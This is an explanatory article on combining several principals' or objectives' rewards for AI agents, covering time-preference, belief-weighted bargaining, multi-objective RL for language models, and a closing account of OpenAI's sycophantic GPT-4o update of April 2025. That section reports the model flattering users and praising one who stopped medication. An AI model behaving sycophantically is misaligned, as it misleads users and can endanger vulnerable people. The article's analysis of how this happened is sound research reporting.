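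Let D be the difference in value between the two plans for principal 2, as valued tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference for the machine tomorrow is w₂D. Both plans have the same action today, so today's reward cancels and only discounting affects today's difference. Discounting principal 2's values and then applying the weight gives w₂γ₂D. Applying the machine's own discount factor γ to its difference tomorrow gives γw₂D. These must be equal, so γ = γ₂. The same argument with a pair of plans that principal 2 values equally gives γ = γ₁. In the example, the machine's discount factor would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

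If all the principals have the same discount factor, the contradiction disappears and a fixed weighted sum works. Otherwise, the machine needs a non-*Markovian* reward, one that depends on more than the current situation and action. The work-and-play agent is always in the same situation, so under any Markovian reward, some policy that does the same thing every day is optimal. A Markovian reward therefore can't make playing once and then working the only best plan.

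At about the same time, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that several other ways of combining objectives, such as maximising the lowest score, can't be written as a single Markovian reward except in degenerate cases. Those rules are nonlinear, whereas Pitis finds the same kind of failure when objectives are simply added.

### Weights that change over time

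The agent can follow its best plan if it remembers its history. Pitis's solution multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. It keeps working after that because play's weight shrinks faster than work's.

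Developers can make the reward Markovian again by adding just one number per objective to the agent's description of its situation. Recording the full history would require far more states, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

The method fixes the ratio between the weights but leaves the machine's own discount factor open, and Pitis warns against accepting a value just because it seems to work. The method also makes the agent's behaviour depend on when it started. After ten days, play's weight is less than 0.3% of work's, but an identical agent switched on that morning would spend the day playing.

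Economists had already found the same rule. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish two properties. A planner is *time-consistent* if a plan that is best today is still best later, and *time-invariant* if its preferences about the future don't depend on the date or on what has already happened. A person with a constant discount factor has both properties, but Millner and Heal prove that a planner that adds up the utilities of people with different discount factors can have only one. Shrinking each person's weight in line with their discount factor makes the planner time-consistent, while keeping the weights fixed makes it time-invariant.

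This answers an earlier, more pessimistic result from *Collective Dynamic Choice*, in which Jackson and Yariv (2011) concluded that when people differ in patience, every efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates. Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency also requires time invariance.

Millner and Heal make a similar objection to the experimental evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose on behalf of a group, and found that three quarters showed a bias towards the present and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. In a 2014 study by the same researchers, subjects chose between options such as 105 now and 160 one period later, and then between 105 in one period and 160 in two. Millner and Heal argue that giving different answers to such questions does not show inconsistency, because the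 subjects made all their choices at one time. To test for inconsistency properly, researchers would have to let the first period pass and then ask again.

### A hotel with two owners

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, extend this work to the problem of computing the best plan. In their example, a hotel earns each of its two owners $3 million a year. At any time they can expand it, which costs each of them $1 million in that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. The patient owner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the impatient one has 1/3. The formula in the paper gives these discounted totals, in millions of dollars:

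| Plan | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Expand after one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Expand after two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Expand after three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The patient owner would expand at once and the impatient one never would, but waiting two years gives the highest sum. A machine that ignores the date can't carry out this plan. It could expand with a one-in-four chance each year, which gives a sum of about 13.67, and no other rule that ignores the date does much better.

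Bahmani and colleagues prove that a machine can always maximise the sum without randomising and while remembering only how many steps have passed. This machine compromises at first, but after a finite number of steps it does whatever the most patient principal wants and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. The impatient principals therefore get more of what they want early on, when they care most.

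Their algorithm finds this plan in polynomial time as long as no two discount factors are extremely close. Without this condition, the machine may have to plan very far ahead. In one example with discount factors of 10/19 and 11/21, which differ by less than 0.003, it has to plan 762 steps ahead. Leaving out the step counter makes the plan worse and no easier to find. Finding the best plan without one is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

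### Should the machine keep to its first plan?

All these solutions assume that the principals' initial preferences should count forever. Whether this is reasonable depends largely on whether the principals stay the same.

Millner and Heal give the example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A time-consistent planner gives each of them half and leaves them to spend it. A time-invariant planner also gives each of them half, but comes back ten years later, finds that Ada has spent most of her share, and divides what is left equally between them. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. In this case, it matters when the twins inherited and how much each has spent since.

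Their second example is a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract, and they differ in how much they care about later generations. Millner and Heal think time invariance is the more plausible description of what would happen here, because each generation will make its own decision. They add that this doesn't show the country ought to decide that way.

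Pitis goes further and argues against using dynamic consistency to set policy over long periods, because it amounts to a dictatorship by whoever decides first. But dropping dynamic consistency completely has a drawback too. If the work-and-play agent has to follow one unchanging policy and treat every day equally, it always works and gets 3.00, when it could have played once and got 3.20 without making its later selves worse off.

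As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*. At each step, the machine sets its new weights to a mixture of the old weights, updated as before, and the weights it would choose if it started today. A number η between 0 and 1 sets the share of the old weights. Suppose that over the first ten days the agent comes to value an occasional day of play, at most one in ten, and cares about it nearly as much in the future as now. Pitis calculates what it would do:

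| η | Behaviour | Value by first-day preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for five days, then one day in ten | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for three days, then one day in ten | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays for one day, works for 14, then plays one day in ten | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays for one day, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the agent keeps 97% of the value measured by its first-day preferences and still adapts to the new ones. This works because the first-day agent discounts heavily, so it gives the distant future little weight. A very patient first principal would lose more, and someone still has to choose η.

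### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the principals agree on how likely each outcome is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) show what changes when principals disagree about this.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake evenly gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

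A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Once it sees the cake, it compares 30w for giving it all to Alice, 20 for splitting it and 30(1 − w) for giving it all to Bob, where w is Alice's weight. It splits the cake if w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the person with the higher weight, whatever the colour. At the two values of w where options tie, it could choose between them by colour, but one person would still expect at most 20.

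Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if, for some starting weights, the machine uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what an action is worth to that principal, and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to sum to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake.

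The calculation is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on new evidence, but here it makes the machine give more priority to what the better forecaster wants, as well as rely more on that person's beliefs. If the principals have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

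After only three observations like the red cake, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. The weights apply to everything the machine does from then on, so Bob could lose almost all his influence even over matters that have nothing to do with cakes. He would have accepted this risk at the start because he expected to win, but after losing he would have good reason to try to renegotiate. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals are willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.

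Critch lists other gaps. A machine that serves only one principal is also Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine which starting weights the principals should agree on, or whether each would do better with a separate machine. Principals may gain by misreporting their beliefs. The proof also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unrealistic if one of them has evidence that the other hasn't seen.

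### When the machine knows better

Pitis objects that bargaining over different beliefs is wasteful when the machine has better information than its principals. Pitis makes this objection to a 2018 paper by Desai, Critch and Russell, but it applies equally to the cake example. Suppose the robot knows that red and green are equally likely. By its estimate, the bet is worth 15 to each person and splitting is worth 20 to each, so both would be better off splitting. The same holds whenever the real probability of red is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, one person gains from the bet, but it is still worth only 30 to the two of them combined, compared with 40 for splitting.

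Pitis suggests evaluating each principal's preferences with a single set of probabilities, such as the machine's. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again, and the machine splits the cake if the weights are equal.

But the principals have to agree to share the machine. If they trust its forecasts, they will adopt them and lose interest in betting, so the two approaches give the same result. If they don't trust its forecasts, each expects 27 from the machine that settles bets and 20 from the one that overrules them. Critch worries that principals who find a shared machine unattractive will build their own. For rival countries, this could mean a race to develop powerful military AI with less time to make it safe. Pitis's objection is therefore strongest when the principals can verify the machine's accuracy before they settle on a policy.

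Pitis also asks whether an objective time preference might exist, which would remove the first problem in the same way. This seems harder to defend. Alice and Bob can check their forecasts by looking at the cake, but no similar observation would show that an impatient hotel owner is mistaken.

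## Accuracy, clarity and conciseness trained together in language models

Developers can also combine objectives before the agent learns them, by adding their rewards into one number. This is the usual way to train a language model for several goals at once. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, a set of rules or another model scores every response on each objective, and training makes responses with a high combined score more likely. Each response receives all its rewards at the same time, so discount factors have no effect. But the score on one objective can still fall while the combined score rises.

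Lu and Jiang looked for such falls in nine open models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion. They used six datasets: two of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K), and one each for following instructions (IFEval), writing short programs (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and summarising news articles (XSum). They compared nine scalarisation methods. Five combine rewards, and the simplest of these, called Linear, adds the rewards with equal, fixed weights. The other four combine *gradients*. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest.

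On MATH-500, every reward is 0 or 1:

- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct.
- Clarity is 1 if the response marks its final answer and shows its steps, which a rule detects from lists or from words such as "first" and "then".
- Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of all the responses the model has written so far in training.

The conciseness rule's reward depends on the average length of the model's responses. As the responses get shorter, this average falls, and the model has to write even less to keep earning the reward.

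### How far accuracy fell

To find out what each objective costs the others, Lu and Jiang trained one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, on each reward alone and then on all three with equal weights. These are its scores on test problems at the end of training:

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
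| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Training on all three rewards raised accuracy well above its starting value, but training on accuracy alone raised it further, to 0.535, so the interference is 0.176. The accuracy-only model also scored 0.893 on clarity without any reward for it, which suggests that accuracy conflicts mainly with conciseness.

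Reinforcement learning is unstable, so accuracy might have fallen late in training even without the clarity and conciseness rewards. It did fall in the accuracy-only runs, but by only 0.059 from a peak of 0.59, compared with 0.141 from a peak of 0.50 in the runs with all three rewards.

Lu and Jiang then ran the nine methods, plus one of their own, on each of three small models, for 30 runs in total. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range. Accuracy suffered interference in 19 runs, of which 18 were among the 20 on two Qwen2.5 models and one was the Linear run on the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They chose the 15% threshold from the data, in which accuracy-only runs lost at most 11% of their range and comparable runs with three rewards lost 23% to 45%. The 19 runs include at least one trivial case, in which accuracy fell by 0.04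 and the model barely changed, but most of the falls were large enough to matter. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model's accuracy started at 0.48, rose to between 0.53 and 0.58, and ended below its starting value under nine of the ten methods.

The damage was worse on some other tasks. On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, coverage, which measures how much of a reference summary the model reproduces, fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The faithfulness score rose at the same time because it measures the share of the model's words that match the reference, so even a four-word summary can score highly if its words appear there.

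Yet the same three rewards caused no interference on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85 and clarity from 0.06 to 1.00. GSM8K also had the moving target for conciseness, so that target can't be the whole explanation. The safety dataset showed no interference either, but that result means little because its harmlessness reward came from a classifier of toxic language, on which the model scored 0.999 before training began.

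The larger models behaved much like the small ones. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.50 to 0.38 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives, and its responses ended at about 650 tokens, while those of the other models shrank to about 100. A response of 100 tokens leaves little room for working through a problem, so part of the lost accuracy may be a trade-off against length. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

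### Why one objective falls as the total rises

Lu and Jiang use what they call a covariance law to explain interference. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, s(y) its combined score, and r(y) its reward on one objective, such as accuracy. Let s̄ and r̄ be the averages of s and r over the model's responses.

An idealised training step raises the average combined score while keeping the new probabilities close to the old ones. The best way to do this is to multiply each p(y) by e^(ηs(y)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The step size η controls how far the model moves. When η is small, e^(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, and the rescaling divides by about 1 + ηs̄. The new probability of each response is therefore about

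p(y) × (1 + η(s(y) − s̄)).

Responses that score above average become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. To get the change in the average reward on the one objective, multiply each change in probability by r(y) and add up:

change in r̄ ≈ η × Σ p(y) r(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η × Cov(r, s).

A small enough step raises an objective if Cov(r, s), the covariance between its reward and the combined score, is positive, meaning that responses with a higher combined score tend to do better on that objective. If they tend to do worse, the covariance is negative and the objective falls.

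Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two responses. One is right but long, and scores 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for clarity and 0.2 for conciseness. The other is wrong but short, and scores 0, 1 and 1. (These scores are graded, unlike the all-or-nothing rewards on MATH-500.) With equal weights, the combined score is 0.467 for the right response and 0.667 for the wrong one. Because the responses are equally likely, the covariance between accuracy and combined score is a quarter of the gap in accuracy times the gap in combined score, or 0.25 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.05. A step of size 1 should therefore lower expected accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.45, and the exact calculation also gives 0.45. After ten such steps, expected accuracy falls to 0.12.

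When the combined score is a weighted sum, accuracy's covariance with it is the weighted sum of accuracy's covariances with each reward. Accuracy's covariance with itself is 0.25, and its covariance with both clarity and conciseness is −0.2. With weights of a third, the total is 0.083 − 0.067 − 0.067 = −0.05, so accuracy falls. If accuracy were combined with only one of the other rewards, with weights of a half, the total would be 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025, and accuracy would not fall. Developers who test their rewards in pairs could therefore easily miss the problem.

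The sign can also change during training, because the covariance depends on what the model currently writes. Suppose that at first 80% of the model's responses are rambling and score 0 on everything, while the right response and the wrong one have 10% each. The average combined score is then 0.11, so the right and wrong responses both score above average and become more likely. Over the first four steps of size 1, accuracy rises from 0.10 to about 0.22, and a developer who looked only at these steps would see every objective improving. By then the rambling has become rare enough for the average to pass 0.467, the score of the right response, so accuracy starts to fall. After 20 steps it is below 0.02.

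### Falls that the law does not catch

The law matches some of what happened in the experiments. On GSM8K, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score averaged 0.057 during the first 35 steps, while accuracy rose steeply, and 0.009 afterwards, when it had levelled off. On IFEval, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts, by far the highest share of the three objectives. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the model got better at following instructions. But this was a favourable test, because the helpfulness reward counts words, up to 150, and so opposes conciseness almost by definition.

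The law does not predict the 19 cases of interference, which occurred on MATH-500. Accuracy fell there from 0.50 to 0.36 under Linear, although its covariance was negative on almost no prompts. Similarly, in the program and summary results, the pass rate and coverage fell while the mean covariance stayed positive.

Researchers more often look for *gradient conflict*. Two objectives conflict if their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step along one gradient lowers the other objective. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle, which is negative when the objectives conflict. In the two-response example, accuracy and conciseness have a cosine of −1 if the model's only parameter is the balance between the two responses. But when Lu and Jiang measured the cosines throughout training on three models, the values were mostly zero or above and drifted towards zero. If no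 pair of gradients conflicts, a small step along any weighted sum of them cannot lower any objective, since every term in the sum either raises that objective or leaves it unchanged. Gradient conflict therefore fails to predict the same falls that the covariance law misses.

Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the law's describing only a single update. This can't fully explain it, because a long fall consists of single updates. Other differences between the law and the experiments could also matter. The law assumes infinitely small updates, but real ones are larger. It also treats each prompt separately, although in a neural network a change that shortens the response to one problem can shorten the responses to others. The covariances come from training prompts, while the accuracy scores come from test problems. The gradient measurements are also limited, because noisy estimates of directions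 in a space with more than a billion dimensions tend to have cosines near zero whatever the true angle is.

### Why models might differ

Neither measure explains why Qwen3 models mostly escaped interference and Qwen2.5 models did not. For this, Lu and Jiang ask when training on the combined score can get stuck. Let V be the average combined score, V* the best achievable value and ∇V the gradient of V. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* requires that

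½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V)

for some positive number μ. Under this condition, the gradient can be close to zero only when the score is close to its best value, so training cannot stall far below it. If μ is small, training can slow down at a poor solution that favours the easy objectives. The paper derives the value

μ = (1/2B) × [p*/(1 − p*) × s* × γ − 2Bσ],

where p* is the probability that the model writes the best response, s* is the score of that response and B is the largest possible size of a score. γ measures how strongly the gradients from the response's individual tokens reinforce each other, and σ is the most by which the model can amplify a small change in its parameters. On this account, a model is safer if it already gives good responses a high probability and if its token gradients point the same way.

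The derivation assumes that scores are bounded and one response is best, that no token's probability exceeds 1 − ε until the model is optimal, and that the gradients from different tokens in a response are aligned. Lu and Jiang describe the last assumption as strong, and it involves quantities that take too much compute to calculate for modern language models. They also tried a training method based on the idea, which forces the gradients into closer alignment, but it did not produce the gains they wanted.

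A further problem with the formula is that μ is never positive under these assumptions. If no token has a probability above 1 − ε, a response of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, so p*/(1 − p*) is at most 1/(εL). By the paper's definition, γ is at most about σε√L, and s* is at most B. The positive term in the brackets is therefore at most about Bσ/√L, which is less than the 2Bσ subtracted from it for a response of any length. When μ is negative, every model satisfies the condition, so it rules nothing out. The analysis may still point to real differences between models, but it does not prove a guarantee.

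The starting accuracy of the larger models doesn't obviously fit the idea either. Ministral-8B began at 0.74 and declined, while Qwen3-8B began at 0.31 on MATH-500 and reached 0.80. This is only a rough check, since p* is the probability of a single best response, not of any correct answer. Even a positive μ would protect only the combined score, which can reach its maximum while accuracy falls.

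### Raising the weight of an objective in trouble

In the two-response example, the right response overtakes the wrong one once accuracy has more than 44% of the total weight, with the rest split equally. Lu and Jiang propose COVER, a method that makes this kind of adjustment during training. It tracks a running average of the covariance between each objective's reward and the weight that the update gives each response. Whenever that average is below a target, COVER raises the objective's weight, by more if the gap is larger, but it never lowers a weight.

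With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500, the outcome depended on the target set for accuracy:

| Target | Final weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Linear) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised accuracy by 0.077 but lowered conciseness by 0.1 and made responses about 60% longer. This is a different compromise between the two objectives, and Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER does not improve one objective without worsening another. The best hint of an avoidable loss is the result at 0.20, where accuracy is 0.03 higher at almost the same length, but that difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

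The covariance also affects the weights less here than the method's name suggests. It normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it could not reach targets of 0.20 and above, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A fixed schedule of rising weights might work as well. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang did test constant weights set to COVER's averages. These scored lower for following instructions (0.676 against 0.714) but higher for helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729), so neither approach was clearly better.

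COVER helped with programs, raising the final pass rate from 0.424 to 0.475, but it lowered conciseness from 0.864 to 0.720. It did not help with summaries. Coverage lost nearly half its value within the first ten steps, when COVER had raised coverage's weight only from 33% to 35%, and it ended at 0.053 instead of 0.054. Faithfulness ended lower than under Linear. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but higher targets gave erratic results.

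All these results came from training with REINFORCE, a simple method. Lu and Jiang repeated the MATH-500 runs with GRPO, a widely used alternative that limits the size of each update. Interference appeared in 21 of 30 runs, again almost entirely on the Qwen2.5 models, and COVER did no better than Linear on any model.

### Putting rewards on the same scale

GRPO turns each response's reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response is than the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With several objectives, developers usually add up the rewards first, which can erase differences between them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this reward collapse.

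Suppose the model writes two responses to one prompt, and one earns both of two rewards while the other earns neither. The totals are 2 and 0, so the advantages are 1 and −1. For a second prompt, one response earns a single reward and the other earns nothing. The totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are again 1 and −1. The update is equally strong in both cases, although the better response to the first prompt earned twice as many rewards.

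*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. In this example, the advantages for the first prompt become 2 and −2, while those for the second stay at 1 and −1. A final rescaling across the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The method also strengthens the signal from rare successes. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an accuracy advantage of 2.65, whereas when half the responses meet an objective, each of those gets an advantage of 1. In the paper's test on tool calling, a model trained this way did better on both correctness and format.

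But separate normalisation still favours the wrong, short response over the right, long one in the example. With one of each in a group, the right response gets 1 for accuracy and −1 each for clarity and conciseness. Its total is −1, and the wrong response's total is 1. Normalisation makes the problem slightly worse, because the gaps of 0.8 in clarity and conciseness now count as much as the gap of 1 in accuracy. For the right response to score higher, accuracy would need more than 50% of the weight, up from 44%.

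Comparisons by other groups are mixed. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for correct answers and limited length. Across five sets of mathematics problems, GDPO averaged 59.3% accuracy with 1,392 tokens per response, while ordinary GRPO averaged 60.7% with 1,568. GDPO's separate normalisation had shifted the balance slightly towards brevity.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

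Fang and colleagues' method, ORPG, computes one gradient for each objective and checks whether the two conflict. If they do, it removes the part of one that opposes the other, an operation called *projection*.

In a model with two parameters, the accuracy gradient might be (1, 0) and the brevity gradient (−0.5, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1), so the conflict halves the progress on accuracy. If accuracy has priority, ORPG removes the −0.5 from the brevity gradient, which leaves (0, 1) and makes the sum (1, 1). This restores full progress on accuracy, while brevity still improves at two thirds of the earlier rate. When neither objective has priority, ORPG projects each gradient against the other.

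Projection does nothing when gradients agree, even if one is so much larger that it dominates the sum. ORPG therefore also shifts the combined direction towards the smaller gradient. This shift grows as the gradients align more closely and is zero when they are at right angles, which could limit its use in cases like those of Lu and Jiang, where the cosines drifted towards zero.

On the mathematics problems, ORPG reached an average accuracy of 66.7%, six points above GRPO, but its responses averaged 2,554 tokens, about 60% more than GRPO's. Training with ORPG made the model's responses both more accurate and shorter than before, though it again struck a different balance between the two objectives than GRPO did.

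Its results on helpfulness and safety give stronger evidence of an avoidable loss. ORPG outscored GRPO, GDPO and a third method on both objectives and on all three datasets. Fang and colleagues found that most of this gain came from rebalancing gradients that agreed, and less from handling conflicts. A good method therefore seems to need to do more than avoid conflict between gradients. The drawback is that ORPG needs a separate gradient calculation for every objective.

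### Rewarding brevity only where it is useful

In the mathematics experiment, ORPG compared lengths only among correct responses, so a wrong answer gained nothing by being short. This may also have protected accuracy. In the two-response example, removing the conciseness reward from the wrong response cuts its combined score from 0.667 to 0.333, below the right response's 0.467. Accuracy's covariance with the combined score rises from −0.05 to about 0.03, with no change to the weights or gradients.

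Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, reached a similar conclusion with a voice assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At one stage they kept only training examples that passed a set of checks, including a limit on how much the assistant said. This filtering improved the assistant's overall performance but made it worse at questions that require a chain of searches, which take more work to answer well. They then rewarded thoroughness on those questions and brevity only where it did no harm.

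Li and Shi compared two ways of continuing training from the same starting point. Preference training on pairs of responses in which the quieter one was better improved some tasks but cut performance on chained searches by nearly a third. GRPO with the task-specific reward improved all four measures they compared, including chained searches, so the loss from preference training was avoidable. Li and Shi credit the optimiser, but the two runs also differed in what they rewarded, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of the better reward.

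In the same experiments, training harmed a goal that the developers had left out of the reward. Before this training, the assistant always looked up information such as a weather forecast while the user was still speaking, if the user named the place early enough. The first version of the task-specific reward covered correctness, thoroughness and brevity but not timing. After training on it, the assistant looked things up early in only 21% of such conversations. Adding a reward for timing raised this to 61% without reducing overall correctness.

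### Clicks and likes against accuracy

Rewards for accuracy and brevity usually come from rules that developers write. Companies also have records of what users click on and like, and rewards based on these can favour different outputs. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese online retailer JD.com that picks out technical terms on product pages and explains them. Shoppers can click on a term to see its explanation and then like or dislike it.

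The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five objectives. Accuracy, completeness and coverage (ideally about 22%) measure the quality of the output. The other two are user interest, estimated from three months of clicks, likes and dislikes, and exploration, which favours terms the system has not used before. Raw clicks were a poor measure of interest because popular products such as smartphones get many and niche products almost none, so the researchers corrected for how often shoppers had seen each kind of product. They also smoothed the rewards so that terms similar to a successful one received partial credit. Without smoothing, accuracy and completeness both stayed below 5%.

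When Mao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO or GDPO, accuracy and completeness fluctuated and then dropped sharply late in training. They attribute this to objectives with large weights overwhelming the rest. Their own method, MMPO, corrects and smooths the rewards. It also ranks the gradients, with accuracy and completeness at the top, and removes from each lower-ranked gradient whatever overlaps with those above it. Finally, it limits how far an update can go in any of the resulting directions. The researchers set these limits by adding explicit instructions to the prompt, such as a request to be complete, and measuring the resulting gradients.

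These are the results on 1,000 products:

| Method | Completeness | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with smoothed rewards | 59.6% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| With ranked gradients | 63.6% | 61.2% | 22.7% |
| With limits on updates | 90.2% | 72.8% | 22.5% |
| With both | 93.4% | 74.6% | 22.1% |

The limits account for nearly all the improvement. This is expected from the paper's equations, because the ranking step has no effect on its own. That step uses the ranked gradients as a new set of axes, expresses the original sum of gradients along them, and then adds the parts back together, which gives the original sum again. The ranking can matter only through the limits, which apply separately along each axis. ORPG, by contrast, discards the conflicting part.

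The size of the benefit is uncertain. Mao and colleagues report that, on the full evaluation set, MMPO beat GRPO by 10.5 points on completeness and 2.9 on accuracy, much less than the 33.7 and 12.1 points in the table. They also compare only ways of training on all five objectives together. Without a model trained on accuracy and completeness alone, it is unclear how much training for clicks and likes reduced quality.

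JD.com also tested the model on 10% of its traffic for two weeks. The value of sales from clicks on the feature rose by 5.1%, and orders rose by 3.1%. But the control group got a different model, DeepSeek-V3, with no comparable training, so the gains could come from MMPO, from training on the company's own data or from the reward for clicks. Higher sales also don't show that the explanations were more accurate.

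## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly by rewarding it, like JD.com's system, for outputs that users liked. The model turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or about to do something harmful. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

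### What happened

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. When updating GPT-4o, developers often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others.

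The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on several rewards. These measured, for example, whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Other responses were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told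 them it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How new rewards can dilute an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the rewards' weights or scores, so the following numbers are invented.

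Suppose the model can give an honest answer, which scores 0.8 on the primary reward, or an agreeable one, which scores 0.6. Developers test two new rewards, each with a weight of 0.3. Each gives the honest answer 0.5 and the agreeable one 0.9.

| Rewards used | Honest answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary and one new reward | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Primary and both new rewards | 1.10 | 1.14 |

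The honest answer still scores higher when developers add either reward alone, so each change passes when tested separately. When they add both, the agreeable answer scores higher. The primary reward's weight stays at 1, but its share of the total weight falls from 100% to 77% with one added reward and to 62.5% with both.

The honest answer starts with a lead of 0.20, and each new reward reduces that lead by 0.12, so the honest answer still wins with one new reward but loses with two. Developers who recorded the size of the lead, as well as which answer won, could have predicted the failure without training the combined model.

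A language model also doesn't always give the answer with the highest score. Suppose it starts equally likely to give either answer and takes one of Lu and Jiang's idealised training steps, with a step size of 10. The probability of the agreeable answer falls to 12% with the primary reward alone, but only to 31% with one new reward added, and it rises to 60% with both added. So a test that counted agreeable answers would have shown a problem with either change alone.

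### Why the tests missed it

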